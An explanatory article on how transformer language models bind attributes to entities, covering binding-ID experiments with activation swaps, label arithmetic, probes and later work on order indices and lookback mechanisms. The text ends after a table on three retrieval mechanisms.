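# How language models bind attributes to entities across token positions, and which probes can read the result

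## What does it mean for a language model to bind an attribute to an entity?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts how it continues. Many texts describe several people or things, and a good prediction then depends on which description belongs to which person or thing. Researchers call the person or thing an entity and its property an attribute. Binding means keeping track of which attribute goes with which entity. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a red, a green and a blue square, where binding means assigning each colour to its own square.

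The passages "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand." and "Alice lives in Thailand. Bob lives in France." contain the same words in a different order. A model that kept track only of which words appeared and how often would have to give the same answer to "Where does Alice live?" in both cases, so at least one answer would be wrong. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave a slightly longer form of the first passage to two families of open models, LLaMA and Pythia, and asked where one of the two people lived.

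If a passage mentions only Alice and France, a list of names and countries is enough, since there is nobody else for France to belong to. Feng and Steinhardt say that binding arises whenever a model has to reason about two or more objects of the same kind. With one country per person, the number of possible pairings grows quickly, from 2 with two people to 6 with three and 40,320 with eight.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, make the distinction exact. They work with images, but their definitions carry over to text. A feature code is a row of ones and zeros that records which features are present. An object code records which combinations of features are present. If the names and countries are the features and the person–country pairs are the objects, the two passages look like this:

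| Passage | Feature code (Alice, Bob, France, Thailand) | Object code (Alice–France, Alice–Thailand, Bob–France, Bob–Thailand) |
|---|---|---|
| Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand. | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Alice lives in Thailand. Bob lives in France. | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

You can work out the feature code from the object code, but not the reverse. If the two passages are equally likely, the feature code leaves exactly one bit of uncertainty about who lives where. For n pairs in random order, it leaves log₂(n!) bits, or about 15 bits for eight pairs. Huang and colleagues therefore define a conditional measure of binding as the information a representation holds about the object code beyond what the feature code explains.

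Psychologists and philosophers studied this problem long before large language models existed. Treisman (1996), in *The Binding Problem*, described it as a problem about the brain, which spreads the parts and properties of objects over many neurons and so needs some mechanism to join those that belong to the same object and keep them separate from the rest. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, had proposed that people register colours and shapes separately and in parallel, and that focused attention then acts as the "glue" that joins them, one location at a time. When attention fails, a viewer may see an "illusory conjunction", the colour of one object on the shape of another. In one of their experiments, six people looked for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs. Search time rose linearly with the number of letters, which suggested that people checked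 the letters one after another, at about 60 milliseconds each. When a single feature identified the target, which could be any blue letter or any S, each extra letter added only about 3 milliseconds on cards that contained a target. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, raised a similar problem for connectionism, the programme of explaining thought by networks of simple units. If a network represents "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" by switching on the features John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient, then "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" switches on the same set, because Mary-patient doesn't specify whether Mary is loved or hated. They argued that adding a separate feature for every combination, such as being the agent of a loving of Mary, would take roughly as many features as a natural language has sentences.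 They concluded that thought needs representations with parts and a syntax, though they granted that a network could implement such a system.

### Token positions, layers and attention

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, then keeps a separate vector (a long list of numbers) for each token's position, rather than combining the whole input into one set of features. It updates these vectors in a series of steps called layers, and the vector at one position and one layer is called an activation. Word order is therefore available to the model from the start, and the open question is how the model uses it.

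Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out the arithmetic of a layer. If h is the activation at some position, the layer produces

new h = h + (output of attention) + (output of the MLP).

The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) applies the same function to each position separately, while attention carries information from one position to another. Both add their output to the vector already at a position, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. This addition matters for binding because it lets the activation at "France" contain both a component that stands for the country and a component that came from elsewhere in the sentence.

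Attention works by comparing positions in pairs. An attention head, one of several that run side by side in each layer, turns the activation at position t into a "query" vector, q = W_Q h_t, and the activation at position s into a "key" vector, k = W_K h_s. The matrices W_Q and W_K are fixed after training. The head then takes the dot product of query and key, which means that it multiplies their matching components and adds up the results:

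score(t, s) = q · k / √d = h_tᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K h_s / √d,

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head adds to position t a blend of information from the other positions in proportion to those weights.

The right-hand form of the score shows that attention multiplies components of one activation with components of another. For example, suppose a head's matrices keep only a two-number label from each activation, which is (1, 0) at some positions and (0, 1) at others. The dot product of two labels is 1 if they are equal and 0 if they differ, so the head detects whether two positions have the same label, regardless of the words there. Feng and Steinhardt speculated that some heads in real models compare entities and attributes in this way.

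These language models also use causal masking, which means that attention at a given position can draw only on that position and the ones before it. The model learns by predicting each next token, and access to later tokens would reveal the answer. Both passages begin with "Alice lives in", so their activations are identical in every layer up to that point. The activation at the first "Alice" cannot contain her country, which has not appeared yet, but the activation at "France" can contain information about Alice. Tokens in a question after the passage can draw on all of it, so a second mention of "Alice" there may hold information that the first could not.

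### Facts in the input and facts in the weights

The matrices in these formulas are part of the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every text. A fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" occurs in many training texts, so the weights can store it, and Barez and colleagues cite evidence that MLPs often retrieve such facts. But the fact that Alice lives in France is specific to this passage. The next user may type the passage with the countries swapped, and the same weights must then support the opposite answer. Feng and Steinhardt conclude that this type of binding has to take place in the activations, which are different for each input.

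Answering their test question requires both kinds of fact. In the passage, Alice lives "in the capital city of France" and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, and the question is which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", the model must get Bob's link to Thailand from the input and recall from training that Bangkok is Thailand's capital.

With ordinary names and places, it is hard to tell whether a model has bound an attribute to an entity or guessed it from prior associations. A model that reads about Pierre and Somchai could guess from the names alone which of them lives in France. *Legible Failures* (2026) prevents such guessing by pairing entities with attributes at random. Each trial draws eight entities from a pool of 47 nouns and eight "obligations" from a pool of 25 action words, and assigns one obligation to each entity. A block of 64 random tokens follows, and then a question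 about one of the eight entities. Because each trial uses new random pairings, an entity's identity carries no information about its obligation. A model that picked one of the eight obligations at random would be right 12.5 percent of the time, so any reliable excess over that figure has to come from the pairing in the input.

### What a probe can establish

Researchers can inspect the activations, but these are long lists of numbers, so the usual tool for reading them is a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes how to run the model on many inputs, record an internal vector for each, and train a separate classifier to predict some property of the input from that vector. Training the probe doesn't change the model. A linear probe is the simplest common choice. For each possible answer, it computes the score wᵀh + b, where h is the activation and w and b are numbers fitted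 in training, and it picks the answer with the highest score. The probe adds up weighted components of h but never multiplies one component by another.

If a probe predicts the property well on inputs outside its training data, the activation contains information about that property in a form the probe can decode. Even this limited conclusion needs a baseline, because Belinkov reports that probes extract a significant amount of information even from randomized versions of a network. He also describes a control by Hewitt and Liang, who trained probes on randomly assigned labels, which a probe can learn only by memorizing them. The more flexible non-linear probes often did well on these labels too, so memorization may partly explain their high accuracy on other tasks.

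A high probe score doesn't show that the model uses the information, because the probe is trained separately and may be reading a by-product. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found information that a model used for some tasks but apparently not for others. They wrote 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters with one trait apiece, such as brave or patient, and recorded activations at the full stops in layer 45 of the 64 layers of Qwen3-32B. From these activations, their probe read the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait with high accuracy. When answering a direct question, such as who in the story was tall, the model relied on the trait information stored with the current character and apparently did not use the copy stored with the next one. It did use the copy in other tasks, such as working out who came after Alice in a list.

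Belinkov quotes several researchers who took a probe's low accuracy to mean that the representation lacks the property, or lacks it in any usable form. That inference depends on the probe reading from the place where the model stores the information and being able to detect the form in which it is stored.

### What an activation swap can establish

To find out what a model uses, researchers intervene in its computation. In an activation swap they replace an activation, or part of one, with material from another input or position and observe how the answer changes. Feng and Steinhardt, who call the general method causal mediation analysis, proceed in four steps, which look like this in the example:

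1. Run the model on the target passage, "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand.", and keep all the activations.
2. Run it on a source passage, say "Carol lives in Italy. Dan lives in Japan.", and keep those too.
3. Replace the activations at "France", in every layer, with the ones at "Italy", and leave the rest of the target passage as it was.
4. Ask where Alice lives.

If the model still answers "France", the replaced activations had no effect on this answer. If it answers "Italy", they supplied the country that the model gives for Alice. In the third step, changing the activations at "France" would normally also change those at "Bob" and "Thailand", because attention carries information forward. Feng and Steinhardt hold those later activations fixed, so the test covers only what the chosen position stores.

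Swapping a whole activation moves everything at that position, including the country and any label. Narrower interventions try to move one component and leave the others. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses one on inputs with two entity–attribute pairs and a query. The experimenters average the activations at the query position over many prompts that ask about the first entity, and do the same for the second. They then take a new prompt about the first entity, subtract the first average and add the second. They count a "flip" if the model now names the second entity's attribute. They compute the averages on half of the entities and test on the other half, so the effect cannot depend on particular words.

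If the model's answer changes in the predicted way, that is evidence that the model uses what the experimenters altered. A probe score cannot provide this evidence. The change is weaker evidence about where else the same fact may be stored. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis can find one real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

### One position or two

A transformer could store the fact about Alice in at least two ways, both of which Bogdan and Lindsey describe using a red square and a blue circle. In the running example, the model could copy information about Alice onto the token "France", or onto the full stop after it. One activation would then hold both the person and the country, and the model could answer the question by attending to the position marked with Alice. Or the model could put a label such as "first entity" on both "Alice" and "France",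 and a different label on "Bob" and "Thailand". To find Alice's country, it would look up her label and then search for the country with the same label. Causal masking permits this because the model can label Alice as the first person before it processes any text about where she lives.

Under the labelling scheme, the activation at "France" holds a country and a label, and the activation at "Alice" holds a person and a label. Neither holds both the country and the person, so a probe that reads one activation at a time would have much less information about which country goes with Alice than if the model had copied Alice onto "France". The question is whether the model stores the fact about Alice at one position or as a match between labels at two.

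## What happens when a model's activations are swapped between inputs?

The labelling scheme comes from Feng and Steinhardt, who released their paper in October 2023 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. They called the shared label a "binding ID". *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) credits them as the first, to its authors' knowledge, to suggest that models use such labels. Feng and Steinhardt's evidence comes almost entirely from interventions on a model's activations.

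### The hypothesis

Feng and Steinhardt number the entity–attribute pairs in a passage k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. They propose that a pair's label depends only on k and not on the particular words, that the model answers a question by retrieving the attribute whose label matches the entity's, and that nothing in the two activations besides the content and the label affects the answer. In its simplest form the hypothesis is a pair of sums. For an entity e and an attribute a in pair k,

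activation at the entity = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

activation at the attribute = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f_E(e) and f_A(a) are vectors that stand for the content, such as the person or the country, and b_E(k) and b_A(k) are the binding vectors. In the running example the four activations are:

- "Alice": f_E(Alice) + b_E(0)
- "France": f_A(France) + b_A(0)
- "Bob": f_E(Bob) + b_E(1)
- "Thailand": f_A(Thailand) + b_A(1)

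The vectors b_E(0) and b_A(0) match in the sense that the model treats them as belonging together, but they don't have to be equal. An attention head could match them because it computes queries with one matrix and keys with another, so it can align two different vectors before comparing them.

### The test passages

Most of the experiments use LLaMA-30b, an open model with about 30 billion parameters. They also mostly use two-pair passages that follow one template, the capital-city version of the Alice and Bob example. The prompt includes the start of the answer, so the model only has to add the city. Every name, country and capital is a single token. Feng and Steinhardt sampled 100 passages for each evaluation and asked about every person in them.

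They also found that the token right after a name carries some of the binding information, so "the activation at Alice" below includes the activation at the next token. Each intervention covers all layers at once, so it does not show which layer a label first appears in.

Any two test passages differ only in their names and countries, which makes the comparisons clean but the result narrow. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) caution that a swap supports conclusions only about the kind of prompts it was run on. Their guide to the method, *How to use and interpret activation patching*, cites this work as an example.

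### Replacing one activation

In the swap from the previous section, the activation at "Italy" from the passage about Carol and Dan replaces the one at "France". The two storage schemes predict different answers to the question about Alice. If the model copies each person into the activation at their country, the new activation contains Carol, and the model finds no country marked with Alice. If the model uses labels, the "Italy" activation has label 0 because Italy was the first country in its passage. Alice also has label 0, so the model should place her in Rome.

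Feng and Steinhardt asked about each of the four people in the two passages. For each question they recorded the average log probability (the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a word) of each of the four possible answers. The results followed the labels:

- With no replacement, the model favoured Paris for Alice and Bangkok for Bob.
- With the first country replaced, it favoured Rome for Alice and still favoured Bangkok for Bob.
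- With the first person and the first country both replaced, it favoured Rome for Carol. When asked about Alice, whose activation was now gone, it spread its probability about evenly over the answers.

Replacing activations in the second pair gave the corresponding pattern. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability, because each activation can be exchanged separately and still work with the rest of the passage. This is strong evidence against the copying scheme for this task, because the model answered a question about Alice using an activation from a passage that didn't mention her.

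The experiment held the activations at later positions fixed during these swaps, so it shows how the model reads a finished set of activations but not how it assigns the labels.

### Moving an activation to another position

The replacement test does not rule out a simpler explanation. Because "Italy" went into the same position as "France", a model without labels could pass the test by retrieving the country a fixed number of tokens after Alice's name.

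To test this, Feng and Steinhardt changed where activations appear to be, using a feature of how these models handle word order. LLaMA and Pythia use rotary position embeddings. Each attention head rotates its query and key vectors by an amount that depends on their positions before it compares them:

score(t, s) ∝ (R_t W_Q h_t)ᵀ (R_s W_K h_s)

R_t and R_s are the rotations for positions t and s. The model applies them anew in every layer and doesn't add them to the activations. If an experimenter replaces R_s with the rotation for another position, the rest of the model processes the activation h_s as if it were at that position, but the content of h_s doesn't change.

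Researchers moved Alice's activation towards Bob's position one token at a time, and moved Bob's the other way by the same amount, until the two had traded places. They then did the same with the two countries. Moving the people's activations changed almost nothing, while moving the countries' caused a small, gradual change. If the model had relied entirely on position, its answers would have reversed by the end of each swap.

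As a country moved later in the passage, it gradually became a more likely answer to both questions, whoever it belonged to. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias, and suggest it arises because rotary embeddings reduce attention to positions farther from the question. The bias applies equally to both questions, so it gives the model no information about who lives where, but it can distort a count of right answers. To correct for it, they subtract each answer slot's median log probability over all passages and both questions, then check which answer comes out higher. The correction doesn't use the right pairings. Most of the figures below use the resulting "median-calibrated accuracy". Feng and Steinhardt leave explaining the size of the bias to later work.

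The position edits are made after the labels form, when the model has already processed the passage in its normal order. A label could therefore still encode that Alice was the first person mentioned, even after her activation is moved. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) later argued in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that the labels do encode order of mention.

Feng and Steinhardt argue informally that factorizability and position independence together imply the labelling scheme. Factorizability means that the activation for the first person named in one input can replace the activation for the first person named in any other, so each must hold the person plus a component shared by everyone named first. Position independence means that the model doesn't use the positions of the activations to pair people with countries, so it must use the shared component.

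### Switching the labels

The additive formula allows a more direct test, because it predicts that one can change a label with simple arithmetic and leave the content alone. Feng and Steinhardt couldn't observe the binding vectors themselves. Adding some constant vector to every b_A(k) and subtracting it from every f_A(a) would leave all the activations the same, so the activations determine only the differences between binding vectors. These differences are enough for the test. Averaged over many passages, the activation at the second country minus the activation at the first is

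Δ_A(1) = average of [f_A(a) + b_A(1)] − average of [f_A(a) + b_A(0)] = b_A(1) − b_A(0).

The content terms cancel in this difference because the same countries appear equally often in both places. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference from 500 samples, and estimated Δ_E(1) for the people in the same way.

They then added Δ_A(1) to the activation at the first country and subtracted it from the activation at the second. Under the additive formula this gives

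- "France": f_A(France) + b_A(1)
- "Thailand": f_A(Thailand) + b_A(0)

Alice still has label 0, which now matches Thailand, so the model should place her in Bangkok. Switching the people's labels instead should also reverse the answers. Switching both the people's and the countries' labels should restore the original answers, since Alice and France would then both have label 1. The table gives the share of answers that agree with the original passage.

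| Labels switched | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Countries only, random vector | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| People only, random vector | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Both, random vector | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The score compares only the two answers the passage makes possible, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5. An edit that only damaged the activations would push accuracy towards 0.5. Accuracies of 0.00 to 0.03 mean that the model chose the other person's city almost every time. Random vectors of the same length as the real differences had almost no effect, so the size of the edit can't account for the result.

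Changing the label at only one position reverses the answer, but changing the labels at both positions leaves it the same. The answer therefore depends on whether the two labels match.

The table also shows that position was not enough to preserve the original pairing, since switching the labels reversed the answers while every activation stayed in its original place. This strengthens the conclusion about position, because moving the activations would have changed little even if the model had used position as a second route alongside the labels. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that when a network has two routes to the same output, either of which is enough, disrupting only one may have no visible effect.

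Editing an activation along a chosen direction can change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how this can happen when the chosen direction is a mixture of two others, a "disconnected" direction that varies with the property of interest but has no effect on the output, and a "dormant" direction that could affect the output but hardly varies in normal use. The edit picks up a difference between inputs from the disconnected direction and pushes it into the dormant one, which changes the output. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) recounts an example from that paper in which an edit along one such direction reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7 percent, while replacing the entire MLP output at the same site changed it by only 8 percent. It also notes a reply by Wu and colleagues that such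 effects can still be meaningful.

The label switch is less exposed to this risk than an edit along a direction found by searching for large effects. A mean difference reflects only directions along which activations at the first and second countries differ on average. A dormant direction hardly varies, so it should contribute very little. Replacing whole activations, which involves no choice of direction, also gave results that fit this account.

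### Longer reasoning and three-part facts

A model could use a label only to look up a country, so Feng and Steinhardt tried a question that requires more than that lookup. The passage says which country each of two people lives in. The question adds that the person living in Paris likes tan, the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, and so on, then asks which colour one of the two people likes. To answer, the model has to get from the person to the country, from the country to its capital, and from the capital to the colour.

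They used the larger LLaMA-65b for this task, and even without intervention it was right only 73 percent of the time for the first person and 79 percent for the second. When one side's labels were switched, agreement with the original passage fell to between 24 and 28 percent. When both were switched, it returned to 71 and 77 percent. If switching one side reversed the pairing and the model kept its usual error rate, agreement would be 27 and 21 percent. The measured values are close to that, so the later steps of the reasoning appear to use the switched pairing much as they would use a real one.

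They also tested facts with three parts, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts". A question gives two of the parts and asks for the third. Across all six ways of assigning the roles, accuracy was 1.00 without intervention, at most 0.03 after a switch on one side, and at least 0.99 after a switch on both. In their example, both people come from Italy, so the model still has only two pairs to distinguish. The results extend the finding to more kinds of sentence but don't establish how a model would label three parts that all vary at once.

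### Which vectors work as labels

If labels were arbitrary codes, only the exact vectors that the model produces would work. Feng and Steinhardt tested this by building new labels. They used the smaller LLaMA-13b to save computation, and proceeded as follows:

1. They collected Δ(1) and Δ(2), the differences between the second and first labels and between the third and first, from passages with three pairs.
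2. In a passage with two pairs, they subtracted Δ(1) from the second pair, so that both pairs had label 0. Accuracy fell to chance.
3. They added a new vector to each pair, of the form ηΔ(1) + νΔ(2), where η and ν are numbers they chose. The entity and the attribute in a pair used the same two numbers.
4. They held the first pair's numbers fixed, varied the second pair's over a grid, and measured accuracy at each point.

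Accuracy stayed near 50 percent when the two new labels were close together and was consistently high when they were far apart. This held for labels between the original three, labels outside the triangle those three form, and combinations with negative coefficients. Random directions, by contrast, had not worked as labels. Feng and Steinhardt conclude that the binding vectors lie in a continuous binding subspace, in which the distance between two labels determines how well the model can tell them apart.

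Their suggestion that attention heads compare the labels would explain why distance matters. Suppose a head scores the label from the question about Alice against the label on each country, using M for the product of its query and key matrices. The right country's advantage over the wrong one is then

b_E(0)ᵀ M b_A(0) − b_E(0)ᵀ M b_A(1) = b_E(0)ᵀ M [b_A(0) − b_A(1)].

As the two country labels approach each other, the term in brackets shrinks to zero, and so does the advantage. This explanation fits the measurements, but Feng and Steinhardt didn't identify the heads.

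The grid experiment also puts the model in states that reading a passage may never produce. It shows that the model can use a wide range of vectors as labels, but gives much less evidence about which ones it creates when it reads. The regular structure may matter more for monitoring a model than the unusual labels do. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) later built a probe on these findings in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*.

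### Labels from other tasks

The label differences so far came from passages about people and capitals, and might have been specific to them. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt applied label differences from other tasks to the capitals task, now with three pairs. They subtracted the capitals task's own differences to remove its labels, then added the differences from a source task. If the source task's labels worked in their place, accuracy should recover.

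| Source of the label differences | What its passages contain | Accuracy on capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | People and countries, one pair per sentence | 0.88 |
| Parallel | All the people first, then all the countries | 0.87 |
| Fruits | People and the foods they like | 0.80 |
| Shapes | Colours and shapes | 0.71 |
| Bios | People and sentence-long biographies | 0.47 |
| Zero vector | No labels put back | 0.30 |
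| Random vector | Random directions put back | 0.31 |

Chance accuracy is about 0.33. The top row is a ceiling because subtracting a set of differences and adding them back leaves the activations essentially unchanged. Labels from the parallel task recover about 98 percent of the accuracy lost between that ceiling and the zero-vector baseline, while labels from fruits recover 86 percent, shapes 71 percent and biographies 29 percent.

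The parallel task uses sentences like "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively". Alice and France no longer have a clause to themselves, yet the labels transfer almost perfectly, so they can't simply mark which words share a clause. In the shapes task, the colour is the entity and the shape is the attribute, so the labels also don't depend on the entity being a noun and the attribute an adjective.

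The weak result for biographies, 0.47, may reflect the method's limits on long attributes more than a different kind of label. The method edits each attribute as though it were a single token, but a biography is many tokens long. In the replacement test on the same task, swapping people worked, but swapping only the first token of a biography didn't. Feng and Steinhardt concluded from the transfers that models could have a binding subspace that many tasks share.

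The labelling scheme is common in their experiments but not universal. They found that in a multiple-choice task, the model instead stores the option and its letter together at one position. *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding* later applied the same idea to models that take both images and text, using synthetic scenes of 3D objects with written descriptions, and reported that these models also assign distinct binding IDs.

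### Larger models and longer lists

To compare models, Feng and Steinhardt used three pairs and rotated the labels. Alice's activation received Bob's label, Bob's received Carol's, and Carol's received Alice's. The model should then assign Bob's country to Alice, Carol's to Bob, and Alice's to Carol. This test is more demanding than the switch with two pairs because the model has to give a particular one of two wrong answers instead of the only one available. They ran the rotation in both directions and averaged the results.

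In the Pythia and LLaMA families, the interventions worked better as the models grew, and Feng and Steinhardt report the labelling scheme in every sufficiently large model they studied. They didn't run LLaMA-65b in this comparison because of the compute required. Some increase with size is unsurprising, since an edit can't redirect an answer that a small model can't give. But Feng and Steinhardt also conclude that the larger models had the more regular structure, although people often assume that larger models are harder to interpret. They speculate that different families may converge on the same way of storing such facts.

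Later results suggest that size is only part of the explanation. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* reports training a transformer with the dimensions of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, on only two-pair binding problems. Switching its labels redirected the answer in 100 percent of test cases, and a network without attention reached the same figure. The variety of the training data did make a difference. The rate was 23 percent with a vocabulary of only five tokens, and 44 percent when each token had appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute. So a small network can learn labels if its training makes shortcuts ineffective. Large general-purpose models may have more regular labels partly because they learn more from the varied text they see, though these experiments did not test that directly.

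Cleaner labels also don't mean that a model can track more pairs. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many pairs a model can hold before its recall drops halfway from its one-pair accuracy to chance. For Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters, recall reached that halfway point at 3, 4, 6, 4 and 4 pairs. In a separate, finer measurement of models from several families with at most 3 billion parameters, capacity rose with size. Within Pythia, however, the label edits became more effective over a range of sizes in which the number of pairs at the halfway point barely changed.

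Feng and Steinhardt also tested only two or three pairs, far fewer than many real documents contain. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that, across nine models and ten binding tasks, retrieval by position in the list becomes unreliable in the middle of longer lists, where models also rely on other signals. Feng and Steinhardt's near-perfect reversals therefore describe the easiest case. Their models also date from 2023 or earlier. Dai and colleagues found related structure in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, which extends the evidence by about a year but doesn't show how the strongest models of 2026 bind attributes to entities.

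### Information that has no effect on the answer

These experiments can't show everything an activation contains, and the hypothesis Feng and Steinhardt tested covers only what affects the answer.

A single-position probe could score above chance on a passage even when the label switch succeeds. Suppose the activation at "France" also held a faint copy of Alice's name, which the model did not use for this kind of question. After the swap with the other passage, that position would hold a copy of Carol's name instead. The model would still answer "Rome" for Alice because it would use the label, so the result of the experiment would not change, but a probe trained on that position might read the name. In a real example, Bogdan and Lindsey decoded trait information from the description of the next character, though the model apparently did not use that information when asked directly who had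 the trait.

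## What information do the shared labels carry?

Feng and Steinhardt's edits show that a model pairs people with countries by a component that their activations share, but not what information that component carries. It could be an arbitrary tag that marks only that the two belong together, or it could encode something about the text, such as that Alice was the first person mentioned and France the first country. Later researchers tried to settle this by finding the directions along which the labels differ and moving activations along them.

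### Order of mention

Dai and colleagues used passages describing seven objects in seven boxes, such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", followed by a prompt like "Box Z contains the". They recorded the activation at the box's letter in the prompt and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, most clearly layer 8, one direction arranged the boxes in the order they appeared in the passage. An activation's position along this direction corresponds to the box's order index, which is 0 for the first box, 1 for the second, and so on.

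To test whether the model uses this index, they moved the activation of the first box along the direction in equal steps:

new x = x + α Bᵀ(Bx + βv)

Here B maps the activation to its coordinates in the order subspace, and Bᵀ maps coordinates back to a full-length vector. The step size is v, the number of steps is β, and α scales the whole edit. In one passage, the boxes held coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, in that order. The correct answer for Box Z, the first box, was coffee. With one to six steps, the model answered stone, map, map, string, watch and meat, respectively.

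The model output "map" twice and never output "coat". Dai and colleagues explain that each order index covers a range of values along the direction, so a step can end inside the same range or jump over the next one. Over many passages, each object's score peaked after a number of steps roughly equal to its index. This agrees with Feng and Steinhardt's result that labels vary continuously and that the model confuses nearby labels.

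Dai and colleagues used two tests to show that the direction tracks the order in which boxes are mentioned rather than their token positions, which also increase with order. In the first, they repeated a fixed clause as padding, which moves the boxes after it to later positions but adds no new box to the order. When the padding put boxes with different order indices at the same token position, the boxes still lined up by order. In the second, they put filler of varying length before the passage. The coordinate along the direction had almost no correlation with the length of the filler and a high correlation with order.

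Objects and boxes from the same pair also tended to lie closer together along this direction than other combinations. But this closeness doesn't depend on the text relating them. In another set of passages, the objects and boxes appeared in the same order, but no object was in a box ("I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E"). The order coordinates of objects and boxes were still strongly correlated, only slightly less than before. Matching order indices therefore mean only that two things hold the same rank in their lists. The model must have some other way to represent whether the passage puts the apple in the box.

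Dai and colleagues recorded activations only in the question, so their results don't explain how the model assigns an index while it reads or how it gets from the index to the answer.

### From the question to the answer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the order indices through the whole computation in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Most of the experiments use 80 stories that Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered correctly, but the researchers also analysed Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

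Prakash and colleagues call the recurring step a lookback. The model copies one piece of information to two later places. One copy, the address, sits beside the payload, which is information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, sits at the position that needs the payload. An attention head forms its query from the pointer and its key from the address, and if they match, it copies the payload to the pointer's position. They suggest that models learn to do this because the story comes before the question, so it helps to store addresses beside anything that might be useful.

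In their account, answering a question about Carla and the cup takes two lookbacks in a row:

1. The model gives each character, container and drink an order index. Bob, the bottle and beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each the second.
2. It copies the indices of the character and the container to the drink's position. "Coffee" now has the address "second character, second container", and its own index, "second drink", is the payload.
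3. When the question names Carla and the cup, the model copies their indices to the final token as a pointer.
4. The pointer matches the address at "coffee" and retrieves the index "second drink". The model has not yet retrieved the word.
5. That index now acts as a pointer itself. It matches the index at "coffee" and retrieves the word.

The clearest evidence for the last two steps comes from swapping activations at the final token. The researchers took the activation from a second story, which reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks. The answer there was tea, the first drink. When they inserted this activation into the original story after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the activation already contained the word. When they inserted it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but not the right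 answer to either question. At those layers, the activation must have carried the drink's place in the order.

To change the address, the researchers used a second version of the story with the two sentences in reverse order. They replaced the activation at each drink with the one at the same word in the reversed version, where its order indices were different. The model then named the other drink, most reliably for swaps between layers 33 and 38. Swaps at the characters and containers had the same effect between layers 20 and 34, but only when the researchers held the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise the address and the pointer changed together and still matched, so the answer stayed the same, much as it did when Feng and Steinhardt switched both labels.

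Some stories also said whether one character could see the other. Prakash and colleagues took a story where the first character could not see the second and replaced some of its activations with those from a story where she could. Replacing them at the sentence about seeing changed the answer between layers 10 and 23, and replacing them at the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither replacement changed the answer alone, but both together did. They attribute the failure of the single replacements to a pointer and an address that no longer matched.

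Their account lies between the two storage schemes described at the start. As in the copying scheme, the activation at "coffee" identifies the drink's owner, but as "second character" rather than "Carla". One still has to look at another position to learn who the second character is. The stories have only two characters, so it's unclear from them whether order indices stay reliable in longer lists.

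### Long lists and three ways to find an answer

*Mixing Mechanisms* reports results for up to 20 groups of items. Its experiments separate three ways a model could answer a question about the passage "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea."

The positional mechanism uses the order of the groups. When asked what Tim loves, the model finds that Tim is in the fourth group and retrieves the fourth group's item.

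The lexical mechanism is the copying scheme, and it uses the name in the question. While reading, the model copied information about "Tim" to "tea". To answer, it looks for the item marked with Tim.

The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself. It helps when the answer comes before the word that the question mentions, as in "Tim loves tea" followed by "Who loves tea?" Causal masking prevents the model from copying "tea" back to "Tim". But the model can copy a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea", retrieve the pointer when the question mentions tea, and follow it back to "Tim".

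When a model answers normally, all three lead to the same word. To separate them, the researchers replaced the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model retrieves a word, with one from a passage with different pairings. In that passage, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea. The question for that passage was what Ann loves, and the question for the original passage was what Tim loves.

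| What the new activation supplies | Answer expected in the original passage |
|---|---|
| The second group (positional) | jam |
| The name Ann (lexical) | ale |
| A pointer to pie (reflexive) | pie |
| Nothing the model uses | tea |

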